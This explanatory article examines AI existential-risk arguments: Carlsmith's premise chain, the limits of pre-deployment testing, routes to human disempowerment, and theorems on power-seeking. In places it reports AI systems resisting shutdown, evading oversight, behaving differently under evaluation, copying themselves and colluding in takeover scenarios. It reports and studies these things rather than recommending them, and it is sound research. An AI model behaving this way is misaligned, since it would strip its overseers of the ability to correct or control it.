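# Premises of AI misalignment risk arguments that pre-deployment testing cannot reach

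## What does the argument claim, and which of its steps can testing not reach?

AI misalignment is a mismatch between what an artificial intelligence (AI) system aims at, or does, and what its developers and users intended. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) compares definitions of misalignment based on a system's goals with others based on its behavior. Some misaligned goals are trivial, as in his example of a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The worrying cases involve power-seeking, which means acquiring or keeping resources, access or influence that the developers and users did not intend the system to have.

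Developers try to catch such behavior before they release a model by running pre-deployment evaluations, which test what the model can do (its capability) or what it tends to do when it has the chance (its propensity). For example, a capability test might check whether a model can break into a server, while a propensity test might check whether it does break in when somebody has asked it for something ordinary and the break-in would save time.

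Some arguments about AI go much further than either kind of test and conclude that misaligned systems could disempower humanity, meaning that nearly all humans would permanently lose meaningful influence over the future. They add that this would be an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. Thorstad and others work from Joe Carlsmith's version, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Carlsmith wrote while working at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy.

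### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that he calls APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, engineering, political or military strategy, hacking and persuasion. It uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The model is good enough to represent how gaining or losing power would affect those plans, so the system could predict the effects of having more computing power about as well as a person could. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, makes plans but does not meet this last condition, because it models only the game.

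Carlsmith splits the argument into six premises and gives each a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. An argument in this form is called a premise chain. Each premise gets a probability assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplying these gives the probability that all the premises hold. An untested step is a premise that no current evaluation of an AI system bears on directly. In the table, the short labels are Thorstad's and the words in quotation marks are Carlsmith's.

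| Step | Premise (by 2070) | Credence, given the earlier steps | Reach of current tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | "It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems" | 65% | Testable now |
| Incentives | "There will be strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems" | 80% | Partly testable |
| Alignment difficulty | It will be "much harder" to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway" | 40% | Partly testable |
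| Power-seeking | Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs "where they seek power in unintended and high-impact ways", with total damage above $1 trillion | 65% | Partly testable |
| Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking "will scale (in aggregate)", as far as "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity" | 40% | Untested |
| Catastrophe | "This disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe" | 95% | Untested |

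The multiplication is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, which comes to 0.051, or about 5% by 2070.

Carlsmith's 40% on disempowerment is a conditional credence. It assumes that people have already built and deployed APS systems, and that those systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage. His credence that both of these things happen is the product of the first four credences, about 13.5%. Someone who puts 5% on the disempowerment step because the whole story seems far-fetched has probably counted the same doubt twice, once in the early premises and again here. Thorstad drops the conditions and treats the six premises as separate claims. That suits a philosopher who wants to ask whether each is true, but because the premises are not independent, multiplying their unconditional probabilities would not give the right total.

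Carlsmith roughly defines "high-impact" as $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars, from all such failures combined. He cites about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, about $770 billion for Chernobyl and about $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States alone. The fourth premise therefore describes damage above Chernobyl's and far below the pandemic's, on a scale that societies have lived through. The damage must also come from problems with the systems' objectives. An AI trader that loses a fortune by misjudging a stock has failed at its assigned job, but Carlsmith would not call it misaligned.

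In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note doesn't give new credences for the six premises, so readers cannot tell which ones changed, and the numbers in the table no longer multiply to his stated estimate. He had held those numbers loosely from the start, and his central estimate varied between roughly 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also regarded the product as a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some premises were false, and he considered adding a percentage point or two to account for this.

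These numbers are one person's estimates. An organization that wants more than that can run an elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts or forecasters. The forecasters may include superforecasters, people selected for their record of accurate forecasts. Risk reporting also distinguishes likelihood, the stated probability of an outcome, from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence behind that probability is and how far experts agree on it. An insurer's 5% chance of a house flood, based on decades of records, is the same likelihood as Carlsmith's 5%, but confidence in the insurer's figure is much higher.

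### Where tests bear on the chain

The possibility premise is the easiest to check. Evaluators can measure each of the three APS properties in a finished model, and the price of running it shows whether it is financially feasible. When Carlsmith wrote, he judged that existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, so his 65% was a forecast about the direction of the technology. Evaluators can now measure much of what he had to forecast. Hacking, for instance, is one of the tasks on his list. An AI agent that entered a big cybersecurity contest in 2025 finished ahead of at least 95% of the teams, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release on an international scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

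The incentives to build APS systems are partly testable. Carlsmith expects people to build them mainly because planning and strategic awareness are useful, and evaluators can test this by comparing a planning agent with a simpler tool on the same job. Whether companies then build and sell such agents can be observed in the market, though not by testing a model.

The premise that alignment is difficult is harder to test. A propensity test records what a system does on the inputs evaluators thought to try, whereas the premise concerns the inputs it will meet after release. The premise also concerns systems that are attractive to deploy, which in practice have already passed their developers' tests. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many problems in advance unless a system deceived its testers, so a clean result is some evidence of alignment. But a clean result can mislead even without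 deception. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees cleverer than humans, which cooperate sincerely in the laboratory because the rewards there favor cooperation. People then put them to work on vaccines, elections and wars around the world, where some of them find opportunities that no laboratory had offered. Their cooperation in the laboratory was sincere, but it poorly predicted their behavior after release.

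Deception may also be a practical concern. AAP reports that some current models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behavior accordingly. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of the same assessment, adds that pre-deployment evaluations do not always predict real-world behavior.

The power-seeking premise has two parts, the system's conduct and the trillion dollars of damage it causes. If a system seeks power during a test, that is direct evidence of the conduct. But testing can't show whether the damage would reach a trillion dollars, because that depends on how many copies are running, what their owners have connected them to and how quickly somebody notices.

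Past that point, evaluations do not directly test the argument's premises. No current test measures whether trillion-dollar harm would grow into disempowerment, or whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Every result comes from existing systems, while the later premises concern systems that may be far more capable. Applying the results to those systems requires a further assumption, which has no row of its own, about how behavior changes with capability.

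### Four obstacles to testing

Four obstacles prevent evaluators from closing these gaps simply by working harder, and they do not all have the same remedy.

One obstacle to testing is that a failed test would itself be the catastrophe. Finding out by experiment whether AI systems would disempower humanity if they could requires putting them in a position where they could. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties a "first critical try" to the first moment, if there ever is one, when AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they tried. A bad result at that moment would teach nothing useful, because nobody would be in a position to try again. Disempowerment in this sense must also be permanent, which no experiment of finite length can establish.

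Experiments can still help, and Carlsmith's essay says explicitly that people can learn from failures that are not existential. Engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt by practicing beforehand in lower-stakes settings that were similar enough to the real thing. It is an open question whether AI offers such settings. *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, quotes both camps. Sam Marks, for example, objects that talk of a first critical try, which he associates with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, underrates trial and error on the non-critical tries. Both sides accept that rehearsals are possible, but they disagree about how much a rehearsal with a weak system reveals about a strong one.

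A simpler obstacle is that the system does not exist yet. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found strong conceptual arguments for power-seeking but little empirical evidence of it in the models of the time. One explanation she considered was that those models were not yet capable enough, or did not pursue goals consistently enough, to show the behavior. A researcher she interviewed illustrated this with the story of an AI that is told to fetch coffee and concludes that it must first take over the world. Only a system capable of such abstract reasoning can fail in this way, and in 2023 none was. This is the only one of the four obstacles that time removes. It ends for each model when its developers finish building it, but it still applies to later models, and a forecast that runs to 2070 covers many of them.

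Whether a bid for power succeeds depends on how society responds as well as on the system itself. Carlsmith notes that society will have better defenses by then, some of them run by other AI systems. His examples range from a model that its laboratory catches trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and can simply shut down, to one that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world and is much harder to stop.

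Suppose that evaluators put a model in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with no connection to live systems, and give it a programming task. They leave within its reach a password it isn't permitted to use, run the task a thousand times, and count how often the model uses the password. The count is evidence of the model's propensity to take unauthorized access, and a high count should worry the developers. Carlsmith calls this sort of misbehavior in a comparatively weak system a "warning shot". Risk analysts use a related term, precursor, for a contained event that could have led to a disaster if further safeguards had failed.

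Sandbox tests cannot show whether thousands of such systems, working in banks, laboratories and power companies, would defeat every later human response, including product recalls, new laws, international bans and defensive software. A sandbox does not include the institutions that would respond, and nobody can run repeated trials of decisions that people have not made yet. Some of those decisions would also be reactions to the sandbox result itself. An alarming result might lead to rules that prevent the disaster, or to a quick patch that hides the behavior without fixing its cause. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published by Singapore AISI, the country's AI safety institute, treats these as separate tasks, listing evaluations of systems, assessment of their downstream impact and assessment of loss-of-control risk under different headings.

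The remaining obstacle is that the catastrophe premise is partly a value judgment. Carlsmith gave it 95% and said he had not thought about it very much. He counts an event as a catastrophe if it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilization, so the premise depends on what makes a future valuable. Thorstad lists several ways to reject it. Some philosophers hold that adding happy people who would otherwise never exist does not make the world better, and others that our descendants might mostly suffer. A third view is that whatever replaced us might be wiser and more numerous than us. Parts of this depend on facts, such as whether the AI systems in charge would be conscious and what they would do with their power. But two people could agree on every such fact and still disagree about whether the result was a catastrophe, and no evaluation of a model would settle that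 disagreement.

Carlsmith narrows the disagreement by specifying that the disempowerment is unintentional. He allows that sharing power with AI systems might eventually be right, provided that humanity chooses it knowingly. How an author divides up the argument affects whether readers notice the judgment that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Hadshar lists disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate steps. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a later restatement by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, combines them in one of its five core claims. If the catastrophe premise has a probability of 95%, combining the steps hardly affects the total, but a reader who puts it at 50% and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers gets a total of less than 3%.

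### Untested does not mean unsupported

A premise can be well supported even if no evaluation tests it directly. In a 2023 review, Hadshar found strong empirical evidence for specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its instructions without producing the result people wanted. The support she found for power-seeking was mostly conceptual argument and formal proof. One researcher she interviewed said their own thinking rested perhaps 60% on theory and 40% on empirical examples, but admitted that the split was close to a guess. Hadshar judged the overall case "concerning but inconclusive". She interviewed six researchers, none of them skeptics, and reviewed the evidence only for misalignment and power-seeking, although her outline of the argument also includes disempowerment and catastrophe.

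The lack of a test is a reason for low confidence in any probability given to this step, including a very small one. Carlsmith's 40% on disempowerment leaves 60% for the possibility that people contain the damage, and no evaluation bears directly on either figure. Someone who sets the step at 2% because no experiment has shown it happening is also judging how governments, companies and machines would behave in a crisis that nobody has observed.

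## How could harmful power-seeking grow into the disempowerment of humanity?

A trillion dollars of damage would still leave humans in charge of the world. Something more would have to happen for nearly everyone to lose their influence permanently, and writers on AI risk have proposed four main mechanisms. One system might gain a capability lead too quickly for anyone to match it. Many copies of a system might fail together. Society might come to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would do more harm than leaving it on. Or people might gradually hand over economic, cultural and political functions until they can no longer take them back.

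Whether capable agents tend to seek power is a separate question with its own formal literature. Most of these mechanisms assume power-seeking, though the gradual one does not require it.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes recoverable catastrophes from three permanent outcomes: extinction, permanent disempowerment, and irreversible collapse, in which people survive but permanently lose the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilization. These outcomes can overlap, and they don't form a scale of severity. For example, a plague that killed billions might leave a world that could recover, while eight billion healthy people could be permanently disempowered.

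Permanence needs evidence of its own, because even fifty years without recovery would not show that every way back had closed.

Sienicki and Sienicki write the total probability as the sum of a branch with a disaster and a branch without one:

P(permanent outcome) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent outcome without C)

Here C is a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and Q is the probability of avoiding all three permanent outcomes once C has happened. Carlsmith's argument has the same structure as the disaster branch, with his trillion dollars of damage in place of C. It doesn't include the branch without a disaster.

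The formula also helps interpret a conditional figure like his 40% for disempowerment. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible futures contain a trillion-dollar AI disaster, and 40 of those 100 end in disempowerment. Better emergency planning then prevents 50 of the 60 disasters that people would have recovered from and 5 of the 40 that they would not. Disempowerment now follows 35 of the remaining 45 disasters, or 78%, even though the number of futures that end in disempowerment has fallen from 40 to 35. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki warn against judging safety by the conditional figure alone.

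### Why extinction takes more steps

Human extinction is hard to cause because people live nearly everywhere. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment people inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. It would also have to overcome humanity's ability to learn about the threat and respond.

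Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, examined this barrier in a 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. One of them, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI system could cause human extinction, not whether it would try to.

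They considered nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and concluded that nuclear war would most likely leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction by pathogens or climate change, but causing it either way would take a deliberate effort to overcome major obstacles. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

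The team also identified four things an AI system would need. It would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without human support. It would need to operate without that support because killing scattered survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

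An AI system whose objectives required only lasting control could disempower humanity without aiming to kill anyone, and it could go on relying on human labor, as every government does. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply by the Existential Risk Observatory, makes a similar point. It gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of its population of 9 million. The reply adds that once an AI system had control, it could bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time.

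The Dutch example supports the claim that taking control is much easier than killing everyone. It is weaker evidence that such control would be permanent, since armies from outside the country ended the occupation within five years. If AI systems took control of the whole world, no outside army would exist, but opposition could still come from within, or from other AI systems.

In accounts of how AI could cause human extinction, humanity is often disempowered first. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies ways in which AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans. It sorts them by who, if anyone, intended to kill: no one, states, other institutions, individuals or an AI system. An event that fits several categories goes into the earliest one on that list. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*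 (Gowers, 2026) recounts that Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then announced that he would leave mathematical research for AI safety.

In the scenario where AI systems intend to disempower humanity, they first win a war with help from human allies. The survivors live pleasant lives but no longer have the power to investigate security matters. The AI systems kill them later, after building an economy that does not need people. In the unintentional scenario, people lose their jobs and then their political influence, and most of them eventually starve when using farmland for machines becomes more profitable than growing food.

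The five categories cover every logical possibility, but that does not indicate how likely any of them is. Critch and Tsimerman offer their stories as answers to people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and they assign no probabilities. In three of the categories the intent is human, so an estimate of misalignment risk should not include all five.

Being spread across the world protects people much less against disempowerment than against extinction. The inhabitants of a remote island might escape a pandemic, but they have little say over the world's armies, banks and power stations. An AI system that controlled those could disempower humanity without reaching the island.

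### One system gains a fast lead

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that most scenarios of AI takeover involve a relatively sudden loss of control, through a jump in capabilities or a coordinated betrayal. In the jump scenario, one system gets so far ahead that it gains a decisive strategic advantage.

A lead matters more when progress is faster. Suppose capability is a single quantity and the second-best system is six months behind. It has about 70% of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but less than 2% if it doubles every month. Someone who expects AI progress to stay gradual and someone who expects AI to speed up AI research enormously can therefore disagree greatly about how dangerous a six-month lead is.

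An AI system with a lead in capability would also have to turn that lead into control over things in the world before anyone responds. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system may excel at mathematics or software engineering but have little influence outside the setting where people use it. Its effects depend on the money, tools and computing power it can use, and on what people have authorized it to do. A system working inside an AI company might start with more resources and permissions than most systems, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra has described a route to takeover through such a company.

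Other AI systems are the natural barrier to a system that seeks power. If several developers have systems of similar strength, people can use the trustworthy ones to detect and resist it. This works only if some of them are trustworthy. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, an AI system that runs a social media service obtains a copy of a more general system and asks it to help take over the internet. The copy complies, and the two systems announce that they are in control. The second powerful system does not help the people resisting, because neither system is on their side.

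Divisions among humans matter too. In the same story, "more than a few percent, but still less than half" of people accept the new rulers, and the war is partly between humans. The story is fiction, but it is a useful correction to estimates that treat humanity as a single player that either wins or loses.

Current systems lack the abilities this mechanism requires. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios adds that AI would have to get much better at long-term autonomous planning, hiding its actions and evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems, and resisting shutdown. Evaluators can watch for each of these abilities, but they cannot observe a lead large enough to overwhelm every rival until it exists, so only argument supports the decisive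 part of this mechanism for now.

### Many copies fail together

A company can run thousands of copies of the same model, and its customers can build that model into services that look unrelated. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two ways such services could fail together. In a common-mode failure, one weakness makes several services fail under similar conditions. In a cascade, problems in one service cause problems in the next, as when a power cut disables the telephones that repair crews need.

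If each of ten essential services has a 1% chance of a bad failure this year, and each failure would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $100 million, however the failures are related. That average can look reassuring, but it doesn't reflect the chance of losing all ten services, the only case that threatens society as a whole. If the failures are independent, that chance is one in a hundred quintillion. If all ten services run on the same model and share its flaw, so that they fail together or not at all, it is 1%.

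This mechanism requires important systems to share a weakness and a trigger. The obvious barriers are variety among systems and independent backups. A backup gives little protection if it relies on the same network or model as the system it replaces, and an AI monitor may miss a flaw it shares with the system it watches. As Sienicki and Sienicki argue, the number of safeguards is therefore a poor guide to safety if several of them depend on the same thing.

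Parts of this are well supported. Engineers have long studied accidents in complex systems and failures that spread through connected infrastructure, and developers use the same underlying models across many applications. But as Sienicki and Sienicki say, those studies do not establish that a failure involving AI would permanently prevent recovery.

A global breakdown would not by itself put anyone new in charge, and people can repair power grids, restore data and replace software. For a mistake shared by many copies of an AI system to end in disempowerment, either the copies would also have to act toward compatible ends in many places and keep what they gained, or the breakdown would have to destroy people's ability to rebuild. Nobody has observed either at anything like that scale. Readers who find the mechanism convincing are often imagining coordinated power-seeking, but a shared software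 error is weak evidence for that.

### Switching AI off becomes too costly

Sienicki and Sienicki respond to the objection that people own the hardware and can switch it off, which seems to answer all of these worries. Gowers describes debates about extinction risk as having layers, starting with the arguments that come to mind first, then the common rejoinders, then the rejoinders to those. This objection belongs in the first layer.

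Proponents of these risk arguments accept that shutdown is often a practical and effective safeguard, particularly for a model running on known machines. It works if people recognize the danger in time, can trace it to machines within their reach, and can stop those machines without creating a greater hazard. The second condition is harder to meet when copies of the model are running in other companies or countries, because stopping one may leave the others running. The third is harder to meet when people have come to depend on the model, because shutting it down may do more harm than leaving it on.

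Suppose an electricity company lets an AI system balance its grid. In the first year, its engineers could take back control in an afternoon. Fifteen years later, those engineers have retired, nobody has trained replacements, and the grid has grown too complicated to run by hand. The company still has the legal right and physical access to switch the system off, but doing so would black out a region. This can happen without any scheming by the system, through a series of sensible savings by the company's managers.

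For this to lead to disempowerment, dependence has to grow faster than people maintain alternatives, and it has to do so in many essential services at once. A regional blackout would do far more harm than a minor malfunction, but people would presumably accept one if they knew it would prevent the permanent loss of human control. They would therefore reject a shutdown mainly when they are unsure which danger they face, or when the people it would harm are not the ones who see the danger.

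*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, describes four runs of a two-hour exercise exploring how such uncertainty might affect a government. Participants played senior members of the United States National Security Council. They first had to respond to a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI agent. Many thought current capabilities would not be enough. They wanted secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down, and they said the country had not done the thinking needed for such a plan.

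The exercise is decent evidence that attribution could delay a corrective response. It doesn't show whether AI agents could spread so widely, because the designers wrote that into the scenario. It also doesn't show that a government would fail if it had months or years to respond, specialists working on the problem, and public support.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats the ability to intervene as something that still has to be created, and urges the United States to build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities and to prepare for international agreements. Robots could make intervention harder by letting AI systems do physical tasks that they now need people to do. A RAND paper on robotics raises the possibility that a software update could put millions of robots under the control of hostile AI systems. It also expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks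 in most contexts, and notes that existing safety practices could help if companies apply them properly.

### Influence passes to AI gradually

Kulveit and colleagues describe how humanity could lose control without a takeover, and perhaps without any disaster. Economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems need people in order to function. If AI removes that need, it also removes the pressure it creates to look after people.

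In the American economy, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and wages and other payments for labor have stayed at around 60% for over a century. Most people have money because companies need their work, and companies make what people want in order to earn that money. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would no longer get their income from wages, and businesses would have less reason to cater to them. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete, so rising wages would not show that workers' incomes were safe.

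States depend on people as taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded by oil needs its citizens less and tends to be less responsive to them, and the same might be true of a government funded by taxes on AI companies. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, whereas an automated force might not. Ideologies that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities, but ideas that AI systems create and pass on to one another would not be limited in this way.

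Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one of these systems to correct another shifts the burden between them. If the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, for example, it would gain economic leverage over people, who would have lost the leverage they once had over it. Competition adds to the pressure to hand decisions to AI, because a company or country that kept humans in charge of every decision might lose out to one that didn't.

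The result could be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people are richer than before but control almost nothing. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs. Even the relative version would count as the disempowerment of humanity if nobody could reverse it.

This is why the gradual route may need no single disaster. Each AI system could do exactly what its operators asked, so a propensity test would reveal no problem, and power-seeking would never have to cause a trillion dollars of damage. The route therefore falls largely outside Carlsmith's chain of premises. It also fits poorly with his requirement that the disempowerment be unintentional, since people would have chosen every step, though not the combined result.

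*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses "gradual loss of control" to mean that smaller disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. That version belongs in the disaster branch of Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, while Kulveit and colleagues' version belongs in the other branch. An analyst who confuses the two could count the same risk twice or leave one out.

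In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the feedback in both versions only makes matters worse. People in them slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, though historically people have often organized, fought over new technologies and changed how their societies used them. He expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive.

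The criticism is fair but limited. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that growing economic power would let companies influence both policy and public opinion. This explains why resistance might fail, but they don't estimate how often it would. Jedlička shows that the path could branch or reverse, but not that resistance would win, and a violent struggle over AI could itself do great damage.

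The historical record is also ambiguous. Labor's share of GDP has held steady through more than a century of automation, so automation has not started the process, and a skeptic may take this as a sign that AI won't either. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to others, while AI may come to compete with them at almost all cognitive work. Their case depends on that difference, because if AI remains a poor substitute for people in some important kind of work, people keep some of their leverage.

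The largest set of observations so far concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for situational disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs become inaccurate or their judgments or actions stop reflecting their own values. In some conversations, Claude wrote a user's romantic messages in full, and the user appeared to send them unchanged. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed severe potential for situational disempowerment. In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users rated them more favorably than average.

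That last finding fits the idea that people may hand over judgment willingly. But Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could seldom see what users did next. A change in who sends feedback could also explain the rise. Someone who lets an assistant write love letters can still vote, strike and earn a wage. Sharma and colleagues also say that the loss of influence described in *Gradual Disempowerment* is more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything they measured.

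The main barrier to gradual disempowerment is that people can act to correct it, but they may be slow to start because no clear moment calls for action. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in military systems the decline in human control might be too subtle to detect before people have ceded authority, and calls for a formal framework to define the problem. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labor and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the proportion of popular culture that humans still create. Governments could begin collecting these figures now to see which way influence is moving, but nobody yet knows at what level people would lose the ability to take it back.

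## Does formal theory show that capable agents seek power?

Most of the routes to disempowerment require AI systems that try to gain or keep power. The usual reason to expect this is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means are useful for almost any end. Whether an agent's goal is to calculate digits of pi or to cure cancer, it will do better if it stays switched on and has more computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the thesis its best-known form, listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources as examples of such means. He combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. If both theses are right, people can predict that a system will have reason to seek power even if they don't know its final goal.

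Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes the claim that power would be valuable to an agent that had it from the claim that the agent would rationally pursue it. Bostrom's statement conflates the two. A billion dollars would help most people with their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail. Predicting what AI systems will do requires the claim about pursuit. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the argument also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

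Skeptics have long suspected that the thesis projects human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the question mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A small example illustrates most of their idea.

### One outcome against three

Suppose an agent must choose whether to let its operators shut it down. Shutdown leads to a single outcome, Off. If the agent stays on, it can choose any one of three other outcomes, A, B or C. Each outcome has a reward, a number for how well it satisfies the agent's goal. The rewards are 10, 5, 2 and 0, but nobody knows which outcome has which reward.

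There are 24 ways to assign four different numbers to four outcomes. In six of them, Off gets the 10 and the agent accepts shutdown. In the other 18, or three quarters, A, B or C gets the 10 and the agent stays on.

Swapping rewards gives the same answer. If Off is best in an assignment, exchanging its reward with that of A, B or C produces a different assignment in which staying on is best. Three assignments therefore favor staying on for every one that favors shutdown. With n outcomes on the staying-on side, the share of assignments that favor staying on is n/(n + 1), which is 99% for 99 outcomes. The agent's favorite outcome is more likely to be on the side with more outcomes, even if the agent has no fear of death or love of power.

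The result uses these assumptions:

- No outcome is more likely than another to get a high reward.
- The agent has a fixed goal and picks the outcome that its goal ranks highest.
- Off counts as one outcome and staying on counts as three.
- An agent that stays on can bring about any of the three with certainty.
- Staying on costs nothing, and trying to stay on carries no risk.
- The agent cares only about the final outcome, and not about how it got there or how long it took.

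### What the theorems add

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves among a finite number of states. Each action fixes the probabilities of the next state, and a reward function gives every state a number. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for state s, V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward an agent can expect starting from s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as patience increases. If rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two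 draws.

Their theorems generalize the swapping argument. When one part of an environment contains a copy of another part plus something more, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favor the larger part as favor the smaller. These models usually represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave. An agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future therefore tends to avoid shutdown if it could remain in other states instead. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favor dodging the ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

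The theorems cover only ideal agents that can observe everything relevant about their environment. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement that the agent choose the best option and ask whether rearranging the inputs to its decision procedure would change its choice. If every input that leads to shutdown has n rearrangements of its own that lead to survival, inputs that lead to survival outnumber those that lead to shutdown by at least n to 1. This result covers many ways of making decisions, including picking an outcome at random. In the example, an agent that picks at random stays on three times in four without wanting power. As the theorem extends to more kinds of decision-making, its "tendency to seek power" resembles a motive less.

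These results concern keeping options open, while an earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares concerns resources. Their agent divides resources among regions of a universe and adds up the value in each. If it is indifferent to a region, it will take that region's resources whenever it can use what it takes to produce more value elsewhere. It will do the same to a region it cares about somewhat if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

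Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds this plausible but unsurprising, since an agent that cares little about something will readily use it up, as he does with coffee beans. The model takes as an input the weight the agent gives to the region where humans live, and he points out that designers could set it high. A defender can answer that nobody knows how to set such a weight reliably in a trained system. That may well be true, but it is the premise that alignment is difficult, which the theorem doesn't prove.

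### From random goals to trained ones

An AI system's goals aren't random, because training rules out goals that would have produced the wrong behavior on the training data. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, examine how much this reduces power-seeking. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behavior in training was the best available.

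An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows why this set can be large. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end fitted the training equally well. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end instead of going to the coin.

Suppose a trained agent can accept or avoid shutdown in an unfamiliar situation. Training has not fixed the rewards of the states it could reach from there, so any rearrangement of those rewards gives another goal compatible with its training. The agent collects the reward for shutdown once, but it can collect the rewards for some other states repeatedly. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown. The proof requires that no reward is negative and that the agent is patient enough to value repeated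 visits more than a single visit.

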